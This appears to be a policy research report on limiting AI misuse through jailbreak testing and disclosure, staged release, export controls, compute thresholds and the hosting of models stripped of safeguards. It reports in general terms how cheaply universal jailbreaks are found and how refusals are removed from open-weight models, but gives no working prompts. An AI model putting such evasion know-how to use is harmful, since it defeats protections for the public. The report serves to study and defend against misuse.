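A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across many different harmful requests. When a host learns of one, it can reproduce the attack, retrain its classifiers and test again. OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used as much computing as one data-centre chip would provide in more than 700,000 hours. The best jailbreak it found initially succeeded on 10% of hacking tasks with the safeguards running. After OpenAI changed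 the safeguards, that jailbreak succeeded on none.

This process depends on someone reporting the problem. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that, among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. For weapons-related findings, both companies require confidentiality agreements that can stop a researcher from warning other developers or governments. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave both work in AI safety research, and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers, so they know the problem well but have an interest in how companies solve it.

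### How much effort it takes to get past the safeguards

UK AISI has tried to break the safeguards of leading models since 2023, and it measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The results below come from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), The Decoder's account of the GPT-5.5 tests, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card.

| System tested | Kind of misuse | Expert effort |
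|---|---|---|
| Leading system, 2024–2025 | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Leading system released six months later | Biological | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Hacking | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Hacking | Often within hours, in every round of testing |

The first two rows show a roughly fortyfold increase in effort. The later rows do not show whether progress has continued, because they concern hacking, which companies had guarded against less heavily. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's red team, reports that the same model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm.

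By December 2025, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It also found almost no relationship between a model's capability and how well it resists attack. Better protection seems to come from the money and work a company puts into it, so more capable models will not be safer by default.

These times probably understate how long an outsider would need. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed AISI the exact wording of its policies, the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts as they happened. An outside attacker sees none of this and risks a ban with each attempt. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's team sending one system thousands of automated prompts before its safeguards failed. Account monitoring is meant to detect this kind of behaviour.

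*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, compares models by estimating what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak by automatically combining known techniques. For the closed model Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find a jailbreak that covered every kind of harm tested, and $24 was enough for hacking alone. A universal jailbreak for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. The tests found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

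GPT-5.6 seems to hold up against attackers with little expertise, whom FAR.AI's method imitates, but AISI broke it using specialists with inside information. Fable 5 may be stronger, since Anthropic says governments and private testers spent thousands of hours on it before its release without finding a universal jailbreak. OpenAI has since improved its models' own refusals. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

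An expert needed about 10 hours to strip the refusals from Kimi K2.5, not much longer than AISI's experts needed to break some hosted systems. The bigger difference is that nobody can restore the refusals to every stripped copy of Kimi K2.5. OpenAI, by contrast, worked to close each hole that AISI reported, although AISI expected to find similar ones.

### What the controls can reach

Controls on hosted models do not apply to a model running on a private machine, where no company sees the requests. They still matter because the strongest models are closed. AISI found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An attacker who wants the newest abilities therefore has to get past a host's safeguards, steal the weights or wait for open-weight models to catch up.

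The largest open-weight models also mostly run on hosts' machines, because few people own enough chips. One indication is the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. Hosts could screen all of those requests if they chose to or were required to. The share of all open-model use that is hosted remains unknown, because nobody can count what people run privately.

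### Hosting a model before publishing its weights

A developer can combine the two approaches through staged release, hosting a model for a period before publishing the weights. It might start with a small group of testers, then sell access to everyone, and publish the weights only if it finds nothing alarming. During the hosted period, the developer can see how people use the model, repair safeguards and still decide not to publish. Defenders also get time to use the model before attackers can run it privately.

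Under ordinary hosting, customers cannot alter a model's weights, so their use does not show what the model would do without its safeguards. A developer can partly address this by letting customers fine-tune the model on its servers. Casper and colleagues point out that such a developer would usually leave the training data unrestricted so that it could observe realistic misuse. Customers with bad intentions would then have little reason to disguise their data, though the most careful attackers might still wait until they had the weights.

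Casper and colleagues also discuss technical options between hosting a model and releasing it fully. A developer could give users part of a model and keep the rest on its own servers, but the constant exchange of data slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. It could make a model run only on approved secure hardware, which many users do not have. Or it could release an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted, but current methods handle only tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading model has.

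Staged release reduces risk only if the developer is willing to act on what it learns. AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights, so outside testing can fit into a release schedule. But if the release date is already fixed, a bad result mainly warns everyone else shortly before the release.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted security partners. Three days later, the US government sent the company an export control directive. The directive required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model, inside or outside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight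 Models*).

Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the case as the first time the United States applied export controls to an AI model instead of to the chips used to train it.

A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which weaker models found the same flaws. One of these was Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, which publishes its models' weights. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government's letter did not detail its concern. But if the tests were sound, the order cut off legitimate users while attackers could still get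 the same capabilities elsewhere.

The case shows how much power a host has. One letter to one company removed two models from worldwide use, which no government could have done if the models' weights were public. The case also shows that this power can be imprecise when the host's identity checks do not record the fact an order depends on, in this case nationality. The government wanted to exclude foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too.

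On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the fix, like the outage, inconvenienced legitimate users.

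Some effects lasted longer. In a note to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need to check their AI users' nationality. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the episode taught foreign governments and businesses not to rely on American models. They point out that the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised access without borders. Z.ai must have built the model well before the order, so the order can explain at most the timing of the release and the sales pitch. The loss of trust is plausible, but Graylin and Rosenwasser do not measure it.

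### Where blocked users go

Blocking a request on a hosted model achieves little if the user gets the same help from a model whose safeguards have been removed. Switching models this way is called substitution. The value of a host's controls depends on how many blocked users give up and how much worse the alternative is for those who switch.

Nobody seems to have counted how many blocked users switch to another model. A host can see that a banned account is inactive, but not whether its owner has lost interest, opened another account or downloaded an open-weight model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that a refused attacker will probably try several models. This is a reasonable assumption, but FAR.AI has not measured it. The growth of open-weight models on OpenRouter does not show that blocked users are switching, since most users of those models may simply want lower prices.

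Some evidence suggests that not all malicious users switch to stripped models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models, and that Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks. People who could get everything they wanted from stripped models would have less reason to jailbreak. Those who do may prefer stronger models, lack the hardware to run their own or not know that stripped versions exist. These reports cannot show how common jailbreaking is among malicious users.

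An attacker whom Fable 5 refuses may not need an open-weight model, because he can try a closed model with weaker safeguards, such as Grok 4.5. One company's investment in safeguards therefore protects the public less when its competitors neglect theirs. Switching models matters most for tasks that many models can do, such as finding the flaws in the Amazon report. For a task that only the newest closed models can do, a blocked attacker has no equally good alternative until an open-weight model catches up.

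Honest users can switch too. A security tester whose requests Fable 5 keeps refusing may move to an open-weight model that doesn't require her to explain her work. If enough people like her leave, hosts lose customers and learn less about how people use AI, while the attackers they hoped to stop may be no worse off.

### Stolen weights

The host of a closed model can control its use only as long as nobody steals the weights. A thief who copied them could run the model without classifiers or monitoring and train away its refusals. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so the extra classifiers that make Fable 5 suitable for general release would not restrict someone who stole it. If the thief published the weights, the model would in effect become open-weight, without the testing a careful developer does before such a release.

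OpenAI says it limits which staff can reach the weights, restricts what data can leave its systems, watches for unusual transfers and has a team that looks for insider threats. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added stricter isolation and encrypted the saved copies of the model. The GPT-5.6 system card gives detailed results for the classifiers but no comparable figures for how well the weights are protected, so outsiders cannot judge how hard they would be to steal.

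A government that stole a leading model might keep it secret, since publishing it would give rivals the same advantage. A criminal group might sell it. An activist might post it online, and the developer could not then recall the copies.

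## Chips and computing power as a chokepoint

Someone who has a model's weights, whether stolen or freely downloaded, still needs chips to run them. Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and large data centres are hard to hide. Governments can therefore try to limit dangerous uses of AI by controlling who gets computing power.

Controlling access to chips can limit who trains leading models, because training one takes so much computing power that few organisations can do it, and they can hardly do it in secret. It can't effectively stop people from altering a finished model, because that takes so little computing power. Whether it can limit who runs a model depends on the model's size.

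### Training, altering and running

OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train gpt-oss-120b. The expert who removed Kimi K2.5's safeguards spent less than $500 on computing. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that buys fewer than 250 chip-hours, which eight chips can supply in a little over a day. A cloud company can easily spot a customer who wants thousands of chips for weeks, but the smaller job looks like the work of any start-up or university group.

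Laws based on computing power also miss the small jobs that remove safeguards. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Someone who modifies an existing model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that removing safeguards takes far too little computing to count as significant, so the most dangerous modifications escape the rule.

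Running a small model needs only a laptop, which no government can ration. The largest open-weight models need machines that very few individuals own.

### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 reportedly has 2.8 trillion parameters. Each takes up four bits, or half a byte, so the weights need:

$$2.8 \times 10^{12} \times 0.5 \text{ bytes} = 1.4 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes} = 1.4 \text{ terabytes}$$

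A top graphics card for home computers has 32 gigabytes of memory. It would take 44 of these cards to hold the model's weights alone, and the model needs more memory to process a conversation.

K3's design reduces the computation needed to run the model, but not the memory. Much of the model consists of 896 smaller networks called experts, and it uses only 16 of them for each token, according to *GC-MoE K3* (2026). The next token may need a different 16, so the computer has to keep all 896 in memory.

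A patient hobbyist can get around part of the chip chokepoint. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a post on Hugging Face, proposes keeping the model's weights in the ordinary memory of an old server instead of buying a cluster of AI chips for more than $100,000. This is cheaper but much slower. The delay may be acceptable for a single question, but not for an agent that has to take thousands of steps.

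Users can rent the chips instead of buying them. Vast.ai, which rents out computing power, advertises in *Kimi K3* that one machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips can run the model. If each chip cost $5 an hour, the machine would cost $960 a day. A criminal group could afford that, and so could many individuals for a day or two. K3 is too large for most home computers, but anyone who can pay the rental fee can run it unless the rental company checks its customers.

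Distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one's answers, weakens the barrier further. At four bits per parameter, a distilled model with 30 billion parameters would take up 15 gigabytes and fit on a single home graphics card. It would usually have less knowledge than the original and perform worse on long tasks, but someone with one narrow purpose might not need the lost capabilities. Gomes cites Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, published in February 2026 with compressed versions for home use, as a sign that useful open-weight models no longer require powerful hardware.

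### How a training threshold ages

Regulators like thresholds based on training compute because a developer can estimate how much computing power a model will need before training it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use these thresholds only to select models for closer scrutiny, and should update them as the technology changes.

They need updating because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests on a single scale so that they could compare models from different years, and estimated these algorithmic gains at about sixfold a year. If a capability takes $C_0$ operations today and the yearly gain is $g$, then after $t$ years it takes:

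$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{g^t}$$

The table starts from $10^{26}$ operations with a gain of six. All costs are based on the same assumed chip, which performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

| | Operations needed | Chip-hours | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $10^{26}$ | 69 million | $139 million |
| After one year | $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ | 12 million | $23 million |
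| After two years | $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 1.9 million | $4 million |

A capability that only a few companies could afford to develop at first would be affordable to many more within two years. The computing power needed to develop it would fall below the EU's threshold after about 15 months.

The decline could be faster. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the computing later developers need to match an existing model may fall sixtyfold in a year. At that rate, the capability in the table would drop below the EU's threshold in about seven months. One critic replied that the estimate relies on models such as Grok 3, whose developers used an unusually large amount of computing to make up for inefficient methods, so later developers could easily do better. The sixtyfold rate is doubtful in general, but it may be right for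 a developer catching up with an inefficient one.

Thresholds also leave out some of the computing that makes a model capable. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its law. Developers have since come to rely much more on distillation, artificial training data and long post-training, which regulators often don't count. A distilled model's counted compute can be low because the heavy computing went into the larger model it imitates.

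By late 2026, even some leading models fell below a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than this to train, even counting post-training. A commenter on backslashN's *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the strongest Claude models may have used more.

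According to the same post, this also matters for international agreements. Some proposals would let researchers publish better training methods, on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster of chips large enough to use them dangerously. If a frontier model takes less computing power than expected, more clusters are large enough to be dangerous, and inspectors might not know about all of them.

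Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a lower threshold of $10^{25}$ operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish blamed reliance on the higher threshold for leaving the Hugging Face attack outside regulation. McCandlish also said the change might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

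Lowering a compute threshold brings more ordinary models under the rule. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed $10^{25}$ operations by the end of 2028, and many of them will probably be unremarkable by then. A regulator who cut that limit sixfold every year to keep up with better methods would reach $2.8 \times 10^{23}$ after two years, close to the $10^{23}$ that the European Commission uses as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. A rule based on training compute can keep up with the newest models or keep covering last year's dangerous capability, but it becomes less and less selective if it tries to do both.

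### Export controls on chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 and has worked with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict the machines that make them. The rules for particular chips have changed repeatedly. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, Nvidia could legally sell chips designed for the Chinese market from late 2022 to October 2023, and again from about February 2024 to April 2025. These chips made up around 15% of Nvidia's sales while they were legal.

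A wider rule from January 2025 would have limited computing power for companies and countries worldwide, but the government withdrew it that May. In August 2025, it agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell two weaker chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue. It has since resumed licences for Nvidia's H20 and the more powerful H200. As of late 2026, the controls are still in force, but Chinese companies can legally buy some quite advanced chips.

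Some buyers evade the rules. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide the chips' destination. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that smugglers may have sent $3 billion worth to China through Malaysia, an estimate inferred from trade data rather than a count of seized goods. At $30,000 per chip, $160 million would buy more than 5,000 chips and $3 billion about 100,000.

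Even so, China has far less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Export controls cannot explain the whole difference, because American companies have also spent far more on data centres.

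There is more direct evidence of shortages. Asia Society's *America's technology siege is working* reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had to limit daily sign-ups for a coding service to 20% of their previous number because demand overwhelmed its servers. DeepSeek's service also regularly slows down or fails. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, argues that well-designed controls delay China's progress and make it more expensive.

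But Chinese companies have still trained strong models despite chip shortages. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese firms' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still produced highly competitive open-weight models by using its chips more efficiently. Moonshot has since done the same with K3.

The controls seem to limit how many customers a Chinese company can serve more than they limit its ability to build a good model, so they are a weak protection against misuse of open weights. Once Moonshot publishes K3, an American host can run it on chips that Moonshot could not buy, and a criminal can do the same in any country where those chips are for rent. A chip shortage might encourage a company to publish its weights, because other people then pay for the computing, though nobody seems to have measured this.

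Export controls also restrict buyers by country, but people in any country can misuse a model. The controls may slow a rival government's weapons programme that needs tens of thousands of chips, but they do not stop a ransomware group that needs eight. Even if they lengthen the lag between closed and open models, they cannot restrict a model that is already public.

### Customer checks and controls built into chips

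A cloud company could refuse to rent chips to someone it cannot identify. It could also ask large customers what they are doing, look for signs that one person is using several accounts, and report suspicious projects. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that US export controls now extend to remote cloud computing, which otherwise lets a foreign customer use advanced chips without importing any. These controls mainly target foreign rivals, so they are not a general check on whether customers intend harm.

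Such checks work best for training, because the size of the order is a warning sign. They work less well against someone who wants to run K3, because eight chips is an ordinary order and a criminal can use a false identity or a respectable front company. They are least useful against someone altering a model, who may need the machine for only a day. A company can learn more by inspecting what its customers run, but many customers pay for private machines to prevent such inspection.

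Engineers have proposed putting the controls into the chips themselves. One design, called FlexHEG, would enclose each chip in a tamper-proof casing with an extra processor that checks whether its use follows certain rules. The processor could confirm that a training run had stayed below a set number of operations without revealing anything else about the model. Gomes suggests starting with three rules:

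- Chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a certain size.
- The most capable models would run only on approved machines, so that nobody could make unauthorised copies.
- Chips would have to renew their authorisation regularly, and would lose some of their abilities if they failed to.

A chip without an internet connection could check a licence stored on the machine until the licence expired. This would let a hospital or a military base keep its systems offline, but enforcement would be slower.

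Gomes criticises existing law for missing cheap modifications, but the plan's record of large training runs would also miss a $500 job. Lowering the size limit enough to include such jobs would mean recording the work of almost everyone who trains a model. The rule that a model can run only on approved machines would do more against misuse, but a model restricted in this way is barely open-weight.

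These controls are still mostly proposals. Existing chips would keep working for years without them, and a determined government might find a way to remove them. Secure areas inside current processors already offer some of the same functions, but most are in ordinary processors, which in one test ran models about 12 times more slowly than AI chips. Gomes thinks persuading manufacturers to take part is harder than the engineering. A rule for new chips could become useful as old ones wear out, since the largest models will probably run mostly on recent hardware.

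### Limiting how many agents run at once

Some misuse depends on scale. A group that wants to break into thousands of companies in one night may need thousands of agents, each using computing power while it works. More computing power can also make each agent more capable. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that agents could solve harder tasks when their computing limit was raised, and earlier AISI results suggested that tests with modest limits understate agents' hacking ability. An attacker with few chips would therefore have fewer and less capable agents.

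The best argument for controlling how people run models, rather than how they train them, is that a model only has to be trained once, but an attacker needs chips for every attack. Once a model's weights are public, restrictions on training can't undo the release, but a government can still restrict the model's use by limiting access to chips.

The difficulty is that the supply is growing fast. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Jason Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. At that rate, the share of the world's capacity needed for an attack with a fixed number of agents shrinks more than fourfold a year.

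An attack by hundreds of AI agents already needs only a tiny share of AI computing power. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used expected shipments of memory from 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many agents the resulting chips could run at once. They estimated tens to hundreds of millions with the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion with the cheaper, open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro. The July attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents. Running that many with DeepSeek would take roughly one part in 2.7 million of the chips' total capacity.

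Chip ownership also extends beyond a few companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that much of the world's AI computing power lies outside the top developers, so a limit on running agents would require many owners to cooperate.

The cost of running a model with a given capability also falls, possibly faster than the cost of training one. Gomes cites an analysis by Epoch AI in which the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, and by a factor of about 40 on tests of medium difficulty. At the 40-fold rate, an attack that costs $1 million to run today would cost $25,000 in a year and $625 in two. These are market prices, which both competition and better technology can lower. They would fall more slowly if demand for running models outgrew the supply of chips, but that shortage would affect honest customers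 too, and an attacker who expects a large ransom could outbid most of them.

Some serious attacks don't need many agents. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the open-weight GLM 5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It used security fixes that had not yet reached users to work out how to exploit the flaws they repaired. Firefox has over 200 million users, and someone with one working attack can reuse it many times without running the model again. Likewise, a person who wants advice about a biological weapon may need only one good model and a long conversation.

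Limits on the computing power available to run models could therefore last longer than limits on training when attackers have to keep pace with defenders. If both sides search the same software for flaws, the attacker's 700 agents matter less when defenders have 70,000. The outcome then depends on the attacker's share of computing power, and agents that need less computing power help both sides. If an attack needs only a fixed amount of computing power, the limit would probably fail as quickly as a training threshold, or sooner.

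### Surveillance and unequal access

A company can count its customers' chips without knowing what they are used for. Eight chips running K3 might be helping a criminal, a hospital or a newspaper investigating the government. To tell them apart, someone would have to look at the work itself, including medical records and journalists' sources. Chips that report only totals would protect privacy better, but nobody could use those totals to distinguish an attack from heavy use by a software company.

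Restrictions would also affect countries very unequally. Gomes cites a count that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, and AI chips in the data centres of only 30 of those. The United States and China together had 49 regions with such chips, and the rest of the world had 52. For most other countries, adapting an open-weight model is one of the few ways to use advanced AI without depending on a foreign provider. A rule that kept large models on approved machines would leave those countries dependent on whoever approved the machines.

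Gomes also argues that restriction can reduce safety by driving people towards smuggled chips, unmonitored hosts and private machines. The smuggling cases support this for chips, but his other evidence is weaker. He cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or knew that staff were using AI tools their organisations had banned. How employees respond to a workplace ban is weak evidence of what governments or criminals do when they cannot buy chips.

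His alternative is to combine monitoring with subsidised access, so that a university in a poorer country would have a good reason to use a supervised cloud service. This would probably keep many honest users on services where someone could detect misuse. Attackers would still have good reason to avoid those services, and most of the models they can run today need very little hardware.

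## Model repositories, hosting companies and limits on release

Anyone who wants to use a model whose safeguards have been removed needs a copy of it or a company that will run it. Repositories and hosting companies can refuse to store or run such models, and governments can also pressure them to refuse. But they can't delete copies that people have already downloaded. How much their refusal achieves depends on how many people would give up if the easy sources disappeared.

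### From the developer to the user

Several people or companies usually play a part in producing and distributing a stripped model. A developer such as Alibaba publishes the original weights. Someone else removes the refusals and posts the result on Hugging Face. Other people compress that version to fit on a home computer and post copies from their own accounts. A programmer may then build an application around one of the copies, or an inference provider may run it for customers.

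10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) traces this chain from January 2024 to early March 2026. It counts 3,471 original stripped models on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 copies per original. Other people made about 1,800 of those copies from one account's 192 models, while the remaining originals averaged fewer than two each.

The original developer can intervene only before publication, by filtering the training data or keeping the weights private. After that, the repository has the most power. Banning the people who remove refusals would be slow, because at least 1,055 accounts have done it and 61% of them published only one model. By contrast, three accounts are responsible for 52% of the compressed copies. Hugging Face could delete all three accounts in a day, but other people could recreate the copies from the public originals, since much of the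 copying is automated.

10a Labs concludes that removing the original uploads does little to reduce availability. The number of copies makes this plausible, but the team did not compare downloads or use before and after a removal. One of the three large accounts, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after the team collected its data, which would have been a useful case to test. The team also used a single AI model to classify the uploads and did not check its labels against human judgement.

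Convenience seems to affect the use of stripped models more than their number does. In mid-2024, programmers published about 30 new applications a month that used or recommended stripped models. By late 2025, they published 140 to 188 a month. Growth sped up in mid-2025, months before a new automated tool almost quadrupled the monthly output of stripped models. 10a Labs links the growth to another repository, which lets people install a model with one command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mentioned that repository, while 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. The timing does not prove the cause, but it suggests that a repository could reduce casual use just by making stripped models harder to install.

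Websites that host application code have a clearer basis for acting, because a program advertised for fraud is easier to judge than a model that answers any question. 10a Labs classed 25% of the 1,643 applications it found as explicitly malicious, such as tools for committing fraud or writing malware. Some companies sell access to models with their safeguards removed, so their customers don't need to download anything.

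Once a user has the model file on a private machine, no company can intervene. The police can still arrest him for what he does with it, but they have to learn about it without a company's help.

### What Hugging Face removes and what it leaves

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as stripped of safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In May, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported over 6,000 stripped models made with one common method, up from about 600 in 2024. Hugging Face has more than 3 million models, so the tagged ones make up about 0.2%. Staff could easily find these models by their tags, but uploaders could stop tagging them.

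Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model stripped of its refusals may help with all of these, but its maker did not necessarily design it for them. In early October, the company took down a stripped model whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that other stripped models by the same person were still available in November, as were models that other people openly marketed for attacks. The company did not explain why it had removed one and left the rest.

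Hugging Face had been similarly inconsistent in handling sexual deepfakes. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that in July 2025 a reporter sent the company links to models for making sexual deepfakes of real people, and it removed some but not all of the models.

A stricter policy is difficult to write. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, point out that an AI model can both contain content and serve as an open-ended tool, so the rules for photographs or videos don't fit it well. Stripped models also have legitimate uses, and NPR's interviewees mention security research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. But police don't need to download the models anonymously, and Hugging Face could limit access to people who identify themselves and explain their purpose. This would inconvenience researchers and deter some casual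 misusers.

Nvidia may soon make the decision, as it agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang (2026) promises in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site will stay open to every model builder and will not require Nvidia's chips. Fortune (2026) reports a debate over whether the deal will subtly favour Nvidia's hardware anyway. The effect on misuse is hard to predict, because Nvidia can afford many more moderators and has a reputation to protect, but it also earns money when people run open models.

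### What happened after earlier takedowns

Nobody seems to have measured how taking down language models whose safeguards have been stripped affects their use. The best evidence comes from sexual deepfakes, where websites have removed both the image models and the deepfakes themselves.

Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, tightened its rules on 23 April 2025. The next day, many models moved to an archive site with no published content policy, according to Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*. In May, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people. Users organised to save these models, and 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face that July.

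*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) had earlier found 33,804 models of real people on Civitai, so the rescued collection was about 15% as large. The comparison is rough because the counts come from different dates and other copies went elsewhere. Volunteers may also have saved the most popular models first. The ban probably made many of the other models harder to find, but it did not eliminate them.

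Wang and colleagues looked at eight sites and found 23,947 image models advertised for purposes that the sites' own rules prohibit or restrict. This broad category includes nudity and copyright infringement as well as abuse. About 41% of the models had copies on more than one site, and 12% were still available after the original site banned them. The archive mostly links to files stored on other sites, so those hosts could break many of its links at once if they cooperated.

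The evidence is stronger on what happens when a website closes. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes without consent. A week later, one of the largest sites for them shut down after losing a critical service provider. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined activity on three other websites until the end of September.

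For each site, they predicted how much deepfake activity there would have been without these events, using a weighted average of activity in the site's other pornographic sections that had closely matched the deepfake section before the events. The table shows how far actual activity exceeded the prediction.

| Section | Extra posts per week | Extra new contributors per week |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes on site A | 737 | 111 |
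| AI-generated images on site B | 103 | 11 |
| Requests on 4chan | 3,294 | Unknown, since posts are anonymous |

Two other sections of site B showed no significant change. In a sample of threads from the 4chan section, 86% began with a request for a sexual deepfake.

Some of this activity may have moved from the site that closed, but that probably doesn't explain all of it. An earlier count found 48,734 posts on that site, or about 130 a week over its seven years. Site A alone gained more than five times that. Better image tools could also have increased deepfakes during 2025 even if nothing had closed, and ordinary pornography would not show the same effect. Activity on site A began to rise in March, before the House vote. The study is good evidence that the closure and the new law did not reduce activity on the remaining sites, but weaker evidence that they caused the increase.

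Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also found no sign that the three sites were removing deepfakes, so their study tests the effect of threatened rather than actual enforcement. It can't show whether total activity rose or fell, because it doesn't subtract the activity lost at the closed site.

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, argue that developers can reduce harm by making misuse harder, even when they can't prevent it. They compare two image models from 2022. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 closed, filtered its training data and screened requests, and Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used it for sexual deepfakes on a large scale. Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion with a filter that users could easily switch off, and modified versions became effective tools for abuse. The two models differed in other ways, so release policy may not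 fully explain the difference in abuse. If it explains much of that difference, developers' choices before release matter more than anything a repository does afterwards.

A takedown might last longer for the largest language models than for these image models, many of which are small add-ons that are easy to store and share. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.4 terabytes, and few websites would host thousands of free downloads of a file that size.

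Takedowns are also less effective against stripped language models, because a repository that deletes one normally still offers the original, and anyone with the right tool can strip it again. The developer of one such tool told NPR that he is working to keep it available if repositories start removing stripped models.

### Whom a ban would bind

If a country banned an open-weight model, repositories operating there would have to delete it, inference providers would have to stop selling access, and most businesses would stop using it. A person with a copy at home would be breaking the law, but the authorities would rarely find out. Foreign websites could still offer the file.

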